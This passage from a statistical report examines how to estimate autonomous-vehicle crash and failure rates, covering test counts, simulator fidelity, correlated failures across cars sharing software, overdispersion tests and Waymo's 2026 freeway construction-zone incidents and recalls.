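That 2026 paper divides the conditions into cells and sets a minimum number of independent tests for each:

tests per cell ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With that many tests, the measured success rate in a cell is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. Getting within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes 18,445 tests per cell. That may be practical in simulation, but an error of one percentage point is very large for a common situation. Getting within one in a million would take about 1.8 trillion tests. The zero-event rule needs far fewer, since 3 million independent tests without a failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at one in a million.

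Choosing difficult scenarios does not always make a car safer, either. Zhao and colleagues recall a study of IBM software in which more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Fixing many such faults might help less than fixing one common fault. They compare the two approaches with a model in which the software has a single fault, and a tester who finds it removes it completely. Before testing, the probability of failure per scenario is *q*. After *t* scenarios drawn at random from ordinary driving, its expected value is

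*q*(1 − *q*)^*t*

After scenario-based testing it is

*q* × Π (1 − *d*ᵢ)^*t*ᵢ

where *d*ᵢ is the chance that one test of type *i* reveals the fault and *t*ᵢ is the number of such tests. Suppose there are 100 scenario types and a budget of 10,000 tests, and only one type contains the fault:

| Share of driving in the faulty type | Share of that type that fails | Chance of finding the fault, random driving | Chance of finding it, 100 tests of each type |
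|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1% |

In the first row, random driving hardly ever reaches the faulty type. In the second, scenario-based testing runs 99% of its tests on other types, although the faulty type makes up a tenth of real driving. When every type gets the same amount of testing, scenario-based testing does better than random driving if the faulty type makes up a smaller share of real driving than of the tests.

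### How well simulators match the road

A simulator can make a driving system seem safer than it is, or waste engineers' time by producing failures that would not happen on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems and reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Most of the studies tried to narrow the gap, and 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation, but only 61 combined measures from different categories, such as sensor data, driving behaviour and safety outcomes. Even those did not necessarily show which differences would change the result of a safety test. Visible flaws in a simulated street may not affect the software, and a simulation that looks realistic can still miss a failure that would happen on the road.

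Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) judged a simulator by what it is used to test, since one that is good enough for testing how a car plans its path may be unsuitable for testing its sensors or the timing of its hardware. One participant said that software may behave differently after engineers compress it to run on a car's computer, so test results from the original version may not apply to the compressed one.

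Zhao and colleagues propose a direct test of whether a simulator gives the right failure rate, which they call Risk Estimation Fidelity. A simulator passes if

P(|simulated estimate − road estimate| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The tester wants 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other. Allowing for chance in both counts, the tester can be only 83% confident, so the simulator fails. An improved version has 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and just passes. The tester then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and gets a rate of 2.83%, with an interval from 2.7% to 3.0%. But the simulator could still be off by up to two points in either direction, so the 90% confidence interval for the road rate is 0.7% to 5.0%.

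The 500 road scenarios alone would give a 90% interval from about 2.1% to 4.7%, so the 50,000 simulated runs made the estimate no more precise in this example. A stricter limit than two points would help, but with only 500 road scenarios, even a perfect simulator could not pass a limit below about 1.6 points.

The difficulty is much greater for crashes, because they are much rarer than near misses. Zhao and colleagues note that their calculation breaks down for very rare failures. More fundamentally, checking a simulated crash rate this way requires enough road crashes to estimate the rate without the simulator. Testers can check near misses instead, but they have to assume that a simulator that produces the right number of near misses also produces the right number of crashes.

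If a safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, the road log does not show whether a crash would have happened without the braking. Engineers can simulate that outcome, but *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cautions that the result depends on the model and may not be definitive. When road data includes these simulated outcomes, a simulator checked against it is partly being checked against another simulation.

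### Missing situations and repeated runs

A situation that nobody puts in the simulator adds nothing to the estimated crash rate, however dangerous it is. The Autoware test covered city streets with a 30 mph limit in daylight and good weather, so more laps could not have shown whether a car would drive into a closed freeway lane. ISO 21448, an international standard for the safety of driving systems that work as designed, requires companies to assess unknown dangerous situations as well as known ones. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ways to reduce the road testing this involves and found none that could fully replace it. The work was funded by Continental, a supplier to car makers that would presumably have preferred a less expensive alternative.

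Repeating a situation does not fill the gap. If the software and the simulator always respond in the same way, simulating the same cut-in a million times gives no more information than simulating it once. Varying the speeds and distances gives more information, but mainly about cut-ins.

Suppose software completes 3 million varied scenarios in dry weather without a failure, so the upper limit on its failure rate in dry weather is one in a million. Snow accounts for 1% of real driving, and the software has completed only 300 snowy scenarios, also without a failure, so the upper limit for snow is 1%. Snow could therefore add up to one failure per 10,000 scenarios to the overall rate, 100 times as much as dry weather could. Another 300 snowy scenarios without a failure would roughly halve the upper limit on the overall rate, which another 3 million dry ones would barely change.

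Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, build this principle into a method for road data. They divide driving into situations such as "rain, low wind, night", and each new observation updates only the situations in which it may have occurred. An analyst can then see which situations have little evidence, whereas a single pooled failure rate would hide this. The same approach would suit simulated miles, though it cannot cover situations missing from the list.

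### Simulated rates and road rates

The best test of a simulator would be to forecast a fleet's crash rate with it, then compare the forecast with the rate later observed. No one appears to have published such a test for a driverless fleet.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, come closest, but they compared their simulation with crash rates that were already public. They fitted models of acceleration and braking to recordings of real vehicles, then used the models to simulate driving. When random variation followed the usual bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. At the real rate they used, about two crashes per million miles, the expected number was about 70. The model fitted everyday driving reasonably well but made extreme manoeuvres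 far too rare. In the recordings, deviations of more than five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common as the model predicted.

The researchers then used a distribution that allows more extreme behaviour. It gave 3.1 crashes per million miles for human drivers and 1.3 for automated cars, whose real rate they took to be between 0.6 and 1.0. Neither result differed significantly from the real figures. However, the published test statistics imply that the human rate comes from only about four simulated crashes and the automated rate from about eight. Four crashes are consistent with a simulated human rate anywhere from just under 1 to about 8 per million miles, so the agreement is weak evidence that the model is accurate, while the evidence that the Gaussian model fails is much stronger.

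A company could run the missing test when it enters a new city, by publishing a forecast from simulation before its first driverless trip there. At Waymo's current rate, 30 million miles would bring about 20 injury crashes, which is enough to detect a forecast that was wrong by a factor of two but not by 20%.

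## How shared code weakens the independence assumption

Twenty crashes are enough to show that a forecast is wrong by a factor of two, but only if the crashes are independent. Waymo's published intervals depend on the same assumption. Cars that run the same software can violate it in three ways. First, every car on a release has the same failure rate, and nobody knows that rate when the release is new. Second, one trigger, such as a badly marked lane closure, can cause failures in several cars in a night. Third, a trigger that occurs once in decades might cause failures across a large part of the fleet in a day.

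All of these produce correlated failures, which tend to occur together across cars because they share a cause. Their effects on an estimate differ greatly, and driving more miles corrects only some of the resulting error.

### One unknown rate for every car

Suppose *m* vehicles each drive *t* miles in a year. An analyst does not know their failure rates but expects a mean of μ failures per mile, with a variance of σ². The variance of one vehicle's yearly failure count is then *t*μ + *t*²σ². The first term is the usual Poisson variance, which comes from chance. The second comes from uncertainty about the rate, and it contains *t*² because the expected count is the rate multiplied by *t*.

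If every vehicle has a different human driver, and one driver's rate reveals nothing about another's, the variances simply add up:

variance of total failures = *mt*μ + *mt*²σ²

If all the vehicles share one rate, the fleet is like a single driver who covers *mt* miles, so *mt* takes the place of *t*:

variance of total failures = *mt*μ + *m*²*t*²σ²

The last term is now *m* times as large because the cars share software, so if one car's failure rate is worse than expected, every other car's is too. Among human drivers, those who are worse than expected are largely offset by those who are better.

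Suppose 4,000 cars drive 52,000 miles each. Together they cover 208 million miles, which is close to Waymo's recent pace. Let μ be Waymo's rate of 0.67 any-injury crashes per million miles, and assume σ is half of that. The expected total is about 139 crashes either way.

| 4,000 vehicles | Variance from luck | Variance from unknown rates | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each driver has a separate rate | 139 | 1 | 12 crashes |
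| All share one rate | 139 | 4,855 | 71 crashes |

A total of 200 crashes would be extremely unlikely with separate drivers but ordinary with one shared rate. Adding cars never reduces the uncertainty per car below *t*σ. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) likewise concludes that, in fleets of AI agents that write software, the harm from a bad model update does not average out as the number of agents grows.

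In this example, σ expresses what the analyst doesn't know about a release before its data arrive. Pooled miles then reduce the uncertainty quickly. If the analyst describes it with a gamma distribution, a common choice for unknown rates, a σ of half the mean is worth the same as having already seen four crashes in about 6 million miles. The fleet's own crashes add to those four. After *k* of them, the remaining uncertainty as a share of the estimate is

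1 / √(4 + *k*)

Shared code makes a release's crash rate hard to forecast, but it is easy to measure after deployment because every car's crashes are evidence about the same rate. The uncertainty about that rate starts at 50%. If the fleet drives 4 million miles a week and crashes at the expected rate, the uncertainty falls to about 26% after four weeks, 16% after three months and 8% after a year. An analyst could never learn that much about any one driver in a group of separate human drivers, since each would average one injury crash in 29 years.

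A shared unknown rate does not by itself make the Poisson interval for a release too narrow. The interval is already calculated for an unknown rate, and if the software and the driving stay the same, it only has to cover chance variation in the number of crashes. The extra variance matters when someone uses one release's record to predict the next release's crashes.

Jang includes that variance in an insurance model of Waymo's crashes. Each software version multiplies the crash rate of every car running it by its own factor, and a smaller effect allows each version's crash rate to vary by city. Before looking at any crashes, Jang assumed that versions differ by an unknown amount, with a middle guess of roughly 40%. With a looser assumption, the predictions for new cities spanned several orders of magnitude.

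Data from individual cars can also show how far they behave like one driver. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), Min and colleagues studied disengagements, in which a test car's automation hands control to the human on board. Their data came from Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox. As *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the model, all the vehicles share one baseline rate, which can change over time:

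rate for car *i* on a given day = shared baseline rate × miles driven by car *i* that day

Min and colleagues also tried a version with gamma "frailty", which gives each car its own random multiplier on the failure rate. If the multipliers differ widely, the cars are less alike than we would expect from their shared software, perhaps because some have a faulty sensor or harder routes.

### Several failures from one trigger

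If one confusing lane closure causes five failures in a night, those failures provide little more information about how often such closures occur than one failure would. The effective sample size is the number of independent failures that would provide as much information as the correlated ones in the record.

Let *S* be the number of failures in a cluster, counting a lone failure as a cluster of one. The total number of failures is Σ*S*, and if the clusters occur independently, the usual estimate of its variance is Σ*S*². For example, ten independent failures give an estimated variance of 10. If each became a pair, the total would double to 20, but the estimated variance would quadruple to 10 × 2² = 40.

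The precision of an estimated rate depends on the variance as a share of the squared total. For the clusters, this is Σ*S*² / (Σ*S*)². For *n* independent failures, it is *n* / *n*², or 1 / *n*. Setting the two equal gives

effective sample size = (Σ*S*)² / Σ*S*²

This table shows the effect for a record of 30 failures in 300 million miles. The estimated rate is 0.10 failures per million miles in every row, and each interval uses the effective sample size instead of 30.

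| How the 30 failures occurred | Σ*S*² | Effective sample size | 95% interval per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 alone | 30 | 30 | 0.07 to 0.14 |
| 15 pairs | 60 | 15 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| 10 alone, 4 clusters of five | 110 | 8.2 | 0.04 to 0.20 |
| 10 alone, 1 cluster of twenty | 410 | 2.2 | 0.01 to 0.34 |

An analyst who ignored the clusters would report the first interval in all four cases. The last interval is rough, because a record with one large cluster gives very little idea of how often large clusters happen. The analyst also has to decide which failures share a cause, which may be unclear for two failures on the same street a week apart.

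A larger fleet may not raise the effective sample size. Suppose confusing road closures appear five times a year and each causes 1% of the cars to fail. A fleet of 4,000 has five clusters of 40 failures, or 200 in total, while a fleet of 20,000 has five clusters of 200, or 1,000 in total. The effective sample size is five in both cases. Operating for longer or expanding to new cities with their own closures would increase it.

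When analysts cannot identify the clusters, they can look for overdispersion, meaning more variation in the counts than the Poisson model allows. They estimate the ratio of the variance to the mean and multiply the interval's width by roughly the square root of that ratio, so a ratio of 4 would about double the width. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends this correction, called quasi-Poisson inflation, for field records in which failures depend on one another.

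Road-safety researchers often use the negative binomial distribution instead. *Bayesian Node Edge Modeling of Road Crashes in Central Bogotá* (2026) derives it by giving a Poisson count a gamma-distributed rate, the same combination as in the example of the new release. The two corrections make different assumptions about large counts. As *Impact of Narrow Lanes on Arterial Road Vehicle Crashes* (2019) explains, the quasi-Poisson variance is proportional to the mean, while the negative binomial variance also includes a term in the mean squared:

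quasi-Poisson variance = φ × mean

negative binomial variance = mean + *k* × mean²

The quasi-Poisson form fits clusters of a stable size, and its relative error keeps shrinking as failures accumulate. The negative binomial form suits a shared rate that nobody has measured yet. With *k* = 0.25, it gives the first table's standard deviation of 71 crashes. Its relative error cannot fall below √*k*, which is 50% here, so applying it to a release with a long record would badly overstate the uncertainty.

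### A trigger that comes once in decades

Suppose the same 4,000 cars average 139 ordinary crashes a year, and each year there is also a 2% chance of an event that causes 200 more, such as a regional emergency that the software handles badly. The event adds 0.02 × 200 = 4 crashes a year to the long-run average, raising it to 143.

In 98% of years, the crash record would contain no sign of the event. There is an 82% chance that ten years would pass without it, and the fleet would have to operate for 34 years before the event was more likely than not to have happened. Until it happened, the estimate would be about 139 a year, only 3% too low, and the clusters in the record would not justify widening the interval.

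Although an error of 3% hardly matters to someone comparing average crash rates, it matters a great deal to an insurer or emergency service that has to prepare for a bad year. Under a Poisson model with a mean of 143, there is practically no chance of more than 300 crashes in a year, but the true chance is about 2%.

If such an event arrives at a constant rate, the zero-event rule puts the 95% upper limit at 0.30 a year after ten years without one. At that limit, these events would add 60 crashes to the yearly average. Showing that the rate was no higher than 0.02 a year would take 150 years without an event. Adding cars would not shorten that time, because exposure is measured in years in which a regional emergency could occur.

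Engineers therefore have to look for such weaknesses directly by asking what all the cars depend on and what would happen if it failed or changed.

### Common-cause models from reliability engineering

Reliability engineers faced a version of this problem with backup equipment. A plant may have two pumps but need only one. If each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million attempts. But a single flood or maintenance error can disable both.

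The simplest common-cause model, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures have a cause that disables all of them. With β = 10%, both pumps fail about

0.10 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10,000 attempts

plus a much smaller contribution from two separate failures at once. The second pump is still useful, but the pair is 100 times less reliable than the independent calculation suggests. Something similar can happen when one AI model checks another. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running the same model often failed together, so engineers could not multiply the agents' separate failure probabilities.

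No car in a fleet is a backup for another, so if the failure rate per mile is fixed, common causes do not change the average number of failures. They only make the totals vary more from year to year. This does not hold if cars that fail at the same time must share limited help, for example when hundreds of cars need the same remote agents.

A closer match for a fleet is the binomial failure rate model. Sudden shocks arrive at random, and each one makes every car fail with probability *c*, independently of the others. A shock therefore causes *mc* failures on average, and for failures that come from shocks,

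variance ÷ mean = 1 + (*m* − 1)*c*

In a fleet of 4,000, the ratio is about 2 if a shock makes each car fail with probability 1 in 4,000, and about 201 if that probability is 5%. At 5%, the average shock causes 200 failures, much like the rare event in the previous example. Combined with 139 ordinary crashes, such shocks would give a ratio of about 6.6 over many centuries, but close to 1 in most decades.

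These models leave out failures that spread from car to car, as when one stalled car blocks the ones behind it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* describes a similar spread among software agents, where a single compromised agent can bring down a whole fleet if each failure causes more than one other on average. That kind of spread seems unlikely for most crashes between a driverless car and another road user.

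### Doubting independence before the test

An analyst may suspect that failures are correlated without knowing how strongly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) quantifies that suspicion by extending conservative Bayesian inference, which uses a worst-case prior, to records in which one mile may affect the next.

They use a model by Klotz with two unknowns. One is *x*, the probability of a failure in any given mile. The other is *r*, the probability that a mile with a failure is followed by another. The correlation between neighbouring miles is

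(*r* − *x*) / (1 − *x*)

If *r* equals *x*, the miles are independent. If *r* is larger, failures come in bursts that average 1 / (1 − *r*) miles, or two miles when *r* is 0.5. If *r* is smaller, a failure in one mile makes a failure in the next less likely.

Besides stating their confidence θ that the car meets a safety goal ε, engineers now state a probability φ that its miles are positively correlated. For *n* miles without a fatal crash, the conservative confidence that the failure rate is below a required rate *p* is very nearly

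θe^(−ε*n*) / [θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ − φ)e^(−*pn*) + φ]

provided that φ is no more than 1 − θ. The lone φ at the end is the important part. It represents a car just worse than the required rate whose miles are perfectly correlated, so that it either fails in every mile or never fails at all. Such a car would almost certainly have a clean record of any length, and no amount of driving without a failure can count against it.

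Salako and Zhao set *p* to 10⁻⁸, roughly the human fatality rate, and ε to one-hundredth of that. If engineers are 90% confident in the goal, the formula gives:

| Miles without a fatal crash | No doubt about independence | φ = 1% | φ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 275 million | 99.3% | 98.2% | 94.3% |
| 1 billion | Nearly 100% | 98.8% | 94.2% |
| 10 billion | Nearly 100% | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| 50 billion | Nearly 100% | 38% | 11% |

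With a 5% doubt about independence, confidence peaks at about 94.5%, just short of 95%. Beyond the peak, more miles without a failure reduce it. Even a car that exactly meets its goal should eventually have a fatal crash, so a long enough clean record looks more like the result of correlation. For example, the test miles might all have been easy, or someone might have failed to record the failures.

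The decline happens at distances no fleet will drive for years, and it depends on an extreme worst case. Waymo's record already contradicts perfect correlation for fatal crashes of any cause, because the fleet has had at least one such crash and hundreds of millions of miles without one. Salako and Zhao find that when a few failures rule out perfect correlation, confidence can again rise towards certainty. However, each failure greatly increases the miles required, and failures in consecutive miles increase them further.

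If the record has a few isolated failures and the engineers' initial belief in positive correlation is at least as strong as their initial belief in the safety goal, the conservative confidence stays at zero no matter how far the car drives. In such cases, Salako and Zhao advise engineers to gather stronger evidence before testing. Belief in negative correlation usually makes almost no difference.

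Assuming independence can be nearly harmless or very misleading, depending on how strongly engineers doubt it. In one example, software completes 100,000 tasks without a failure. If the engineers are sure that the tasks are independent, the 99% upper limit on the failure probability is 4.7 in 100,000. If they have a 0.35% doubt about independence, the limit rises to 1 in 10.

The Klotz model is seriously limited for a fleet because it describes one sequence of miles, in which each mile depends only on the one before. Thousands of cars drive at the same time, and two of them may fail at the same road closure hours apart, with many uneventful miles in between. Salako and Zhao acknowledge this limited dependence and the model's assumption that the type of correlation never changes. Their table of beliefs and consequences is more useful here as a warning about long records without failures than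 as a measurement of how driverless cars fail together.

### Why injury crashes may be nearly independent

The best argument for Poisson intervals is that most crashes involve another road user. If a distracted driver hits a Waymo in Phoenix and a cyclist hits another in Los Angeles two days later, the cars run the same software, but the events that led to the crashes are unrelated. Very few of Waymo's injury crashes were single-vehicle crashes. It had no single-vehicle airbag crashes, although human rates would predict 54.

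The total number of crashes across millions of trips closely follows the Poisson model if each trip has a small, independent chance of a crash, even if that chance varies between trips. Differences between busy junctions and quiet streets, or between day and night, do not by themselves cause overdispersion if the mix of driving stays the same.

A shared software fault can raise the crash rate without causing clusters of crashes. Suppose a release makes every car brake too sharply for shadows, so other drivers rear-end them more often. Each crash still depends on whether someone is following too closely, so the crashes will be scattered across cities and weeks, and a Poisson interval around the higher rate will still be about the right width.

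Moderate clustering would also change Waymo's results very little. If all 183 any-injury crashes had come in pairs, the interval would widen from 0.58–0.78 per million miles to about 0.54–0.83. Its upper limit would reach the human benchmark of 3.77 only if the 183 crashes carried no more information than a single independent crash. Clustering could affect the serious-injury rate more, because that rate is based on only three crashes. If two of them had shared a trigger, the upper limit would rise from 0.032 to about 0.04, still far below the human rate of 0.21.

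Zhao and colleagues, in their 2019 study of road testing, likewise defend independence as an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. They concede that it may fail when the software changes or when road and weather conditions affect many miles together. They also argue that simple safety subsystems might keep a car's overall failure rate steady even while its machine-learned software changes. That could justify assuming a constant rate, but a single trigger could still cause the same safety subsystem to fail in many cars.

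Independence is much harder to defend for failures that other road users don't help cause. A car's software can make it enter a closed lane or block an ambulance, and the next car to arrive, running the same software, may do the same. For these failures, a Poisson interval based on the raw count is probably too narrow, so an analyst should group them by trigger first. Bad weather can also link ordinary crashes, since a sudden storm makes all the human drivers around the fleet more dangerous at the same time.

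### Testing the counts for clusters

The disagreement about ordinary crashes is partly one that data can settle. An analyst divides the record into periods and works out how many crashes each should have had from its mileage and the overall crash rate. With *N* for the observed count, *E* for the expected count and *j* periods, the test statistic is

ratio = [Σ (*N* − *E*)² / *E*] / (*j* − 1)

If crashes are independent and the rate is constant, the ratio should be close to 1. A ratio well above 1 is a sign of overdispersion. *Extracting useful information from connected vehicle data* (2018), a study of crashes at intersections, also describes a more formal alternative, the Lagrange multiplier test.

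The adjustment for mileage is essential in a growing fleet, because growth alone can make crashes look strongly clustered. Suppose a fleet drives 20, 30, 40 and 50 million miles in four successive quarters and has 12, 22, 24 and 40 crashes. The variance of the raw counts is 5.5 times their mean. The overall rate is 0.7 crashes per million miles, so the expected counts are 14, 21, 28 and 35. Adjusting for these lowers the ratio to 0.54, so growth in mileage accounts for all the excess variance.

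Hidden differences in risk can have the same effect as growth. *Bayesian Selection of Edge Spectral Modes for Crash Counts* (2026), a study of city streets, warns that unequal exposure and unmeasured influences can raise the variance of counts even when each street's crashes have no extra random variation. A fleet that moved into a more dangerous city halfway through the year could fail the test even if none of its crashes shared a trigger.

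Overdispersion in road-safety research is not good evidence about whether one driverless fleet's crashes cluster from week to week, because it can come from differences between roads. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) found overdispersion in crash counts for road segments, some of which are more dangerous than others, and followed the US Highway Safety Manual in using the negative binomial distribution.

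The length of the periods affects how much the test can detect. If every crash came in a pair, and there were about 139 crashes a year, the test would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting the pairing from 12 monthly counts. With weekly counts, the chance would be about nine in ten, as long as both crashes in a pair fell in the same week. Waymo updates its mileage totals by quarter, so an outsider would have to estimate the weekly miles, while the company could run the test exactly.

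A ratio near 1 would be evidence that ordinary crashes do not cluster. It would not help estimate the risk from a regional emergency that had not happened yet. It also would not help estimate how much the rate might change with the next release, because all the periods under one release share the same rate.

Nobody appears to have published this test for a single driverless fleet. The nearest result is in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which counted 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in news reports from July 2014 to February 2025. The monthly counts had a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75, a variance-to-mean ratio of 1.2. Independent events would produce a ratio that high by chance about one time in twenty, and a negative binomial model fitted the counts barely better than a Poisson model.

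This is only weak evidence for the Poisson model, because the data mix many companies, include Teslas with a human supervising, and are not adjusted in this comparison for mileage that grew roughly a hundredfold. They also depend on what journalists chose to cover. Abraham and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between the news counts and the collisions that companies had to report to California. Clusters of minor crashes in one company's fleet could easily be missing from the news counts.

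## When many cars made the same mistake

The clearest clusters in Waymo's record involved no crashes. On four days in 2026, several of its cars drove into closed freeway lanes, apparently because of a weakness in their shared software. These incidents led to two recalls and a ban from California's freeways.

### The spring incidents and the June recall

Waymo's report to NHTSA for the June recall lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone on 11 April, and five more did the same on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between closure cones into lanes under construction. The list may be incomplete, because Waymo wrote that its safety committee had considered "these and other events".

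The Phoenix cars did not recognise the closures. Waymo blamed the Bay Area failures on software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. One passenger's account fits the first explanation. Elliot Slade was riding on Highway 101 in May when his car reached a construction zone, according to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*. The car tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up while a highway patrol car chased it.

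Waymo's committee began its review on 20 April, the day after the five Phoenix entries, and then restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars responded to closures. Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, pointed out that Waymo had taken no apparent action immediately after the first entry, on 11 April. After the seven entries in May, the committee restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June Waymo's safety board decided on a recall.

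The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. The recall report dates the return to freeways to 25 June, but Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a reposted news article, dates it to 29 July, with Phoenix first. The later date may be when Waymo resumed freeway rides for customers.

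### The autumn incidents and California's ban

Waymo counted eight more entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. These presumably include an incident on 5 November, when three cars drove into a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and several officers had to block it with their vehicles.

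On 6 November Waymo also made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into freeway lanes coned off for construction.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reported that a DMV spokesperson said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV added that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and Waymo's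 corrective action over the May incidents. To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Waymo also suspended commercial freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the order did not require. It continued freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed the recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed lanes, and it was still working on a remedy when The Straits Times reported the filing.

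Waymo described recalls of this kind as a standard part of its safety process. According to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". They were rare compared with the company's half a million trips a week, but 18 of the 24 entries happened on four days, so they were not isolated from one another.

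### Which cars entered the same closure

To measure how strongly the entries were correlated, an analyst needs to know which cars failed at the same place. The public accounts show this for only a few of the cars.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Cars | Did they enter the same closure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Only one car |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | Unclear |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Unclear, but likely for at least some |
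| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame | 3 | Yes, by most accounts |
| 9 November | Not stated | 3 | Unclear |
| Other dates from 1 October to 6 November | Not stated | 5 | Unclear |

The seven Bay Area cars probably did not fail at seven unrelated places, although the June recall report groups the spring construction-zone entries by date and region and does not name the roads. Waymo had offered freeway rides in California since November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, but the DMV traced the construction-zone entries back only to 18 May. After about six months with no entries on the DMV's list, it would be a remarkable coincidence if seven separate closures caused the same error on one day.

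Reports conflict on whether the three cars near Burlingame entered the same construction zone. Kelety and Potter describe a single zone, while Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* refers to zones entered on "separate occasions". Both could be partly right if the cars reached the same closure at different times. The three failures would still belong in one cluster, because the same arrangement of cones would have caused them all.

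### Thirteen incidents that count as three

The effective sample size is the squared total divided by the sum of the squared cluster sizes. If the seven Bay Area entries formed one cluster and the other six were separate, then

effective sample size = 13² / (7² + 6 × 1²) = 169 / 55 = 3.1

The 13 incidents would therefore provide about as much information on the failure rate as three independent ones. If the five Phoenix cars on 19 April also shared a closure, the sum of squares would be 7² + 5² + 1² = 75, and the effective sample size would fall to 2.3.

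The estimated rate is still 13 divided by the freeway miles driven. Outsiders cannot calculate it, because the recall report gives no freeway mileage and a cell on Waymo's mileage map can contain both a freeway and the streets around it.

An invented figure of 10 million freeway miles shows how much the clusters widen the interval. The estimated rate is 1.3 entries per million miles in every row:

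| Assumption about the 13 spring entries | Effective sample size | 95% interval per million freeway miles |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 13 | 0.7 to 2.2 |
| Seven together, six separate | 3.1 | 0.3 to 3.8 |
| One cluster on each date | 2.3 | 0.2 to 4.4 |

In the first row, the upper limit is about three times the lower one. In the second, it is about 14 times the lower one, the same as for Waymo's three serious-injury crashes. A different mileage would change all the rates by the same factor, so these ratios would stay the same.

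Suppose that, of the 11 autumn entries, the three cars on 5 November formed one cluster, the three on 9 November formed another, and the remaining five were separate. The effective sample size is then 11² / (3² + 3² + 5) = 121 / 23 = 5.3. If those five had also shared a closure, forming a third cluster, it would be 2.8.

An analyst would struggle to tell whether the June software had helped, even with the freeway mileage for both periods, because each period provides so little information. If all 24 entries were independent, the rate per mile would have to change by a factor of about 2.2 for the difference to be statistically significant. With one cluster of seven in spring and two clusters of three in autumn, the factor would have to be about four. The autumn entries do show that the fix was incomplete, since the cars were still entering closed lanes.

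The number of entries also does not show how often a car that reaches a confusing closure mishandles it. If ten Waymos reached the closures on 18 May and seven drove in, the software failed 70% of the time. If 700 reached them, it failed 1% of the time. The recall report would list seven entries either way, because it does not count the cars that drove past correctly.

The size of a cluster also depends on how quickly the company reacts. Suppose two cars an hour reach a confusing closure and each has a 50% chance of entering it. The fleet would average one entry an hour until somebody moved the cones or kept the cars away. If that took seven hours, there would be about seven entries. A company that noticed the first entry and redirected its fleet within minutes would usually have only one, even if its software were no better.

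### One flooded road and 3,791 faulty cars

The flood recall of May 2026 began with one empty car that drove into floodwater in San Antonio on 20 April. The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Waymo then told NHTSA that all 3,791 vehicles covered by the recall had the defect.

If a wheel came off one car because of a weak bolt, engineers would have to inspect other cars to find out how many had the same fault. With a software fault, they can work out which release produced the behaviour and look up which cars have it. Waymo identified the affected vehicles this way, using its records of their software and whether they could drive without a human. The figure of 100% came from those records and didn't depend on other cars failing first.

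Crash counts would have been a poor way to find this fault in advance. When only some cars are faulty, an analyst may notice that they fail more often than the others. Every car in this fleet had the fault, so there were no sound cars for comparison, and each car could build up a good record as long as it never encountered deep water on a fast road.

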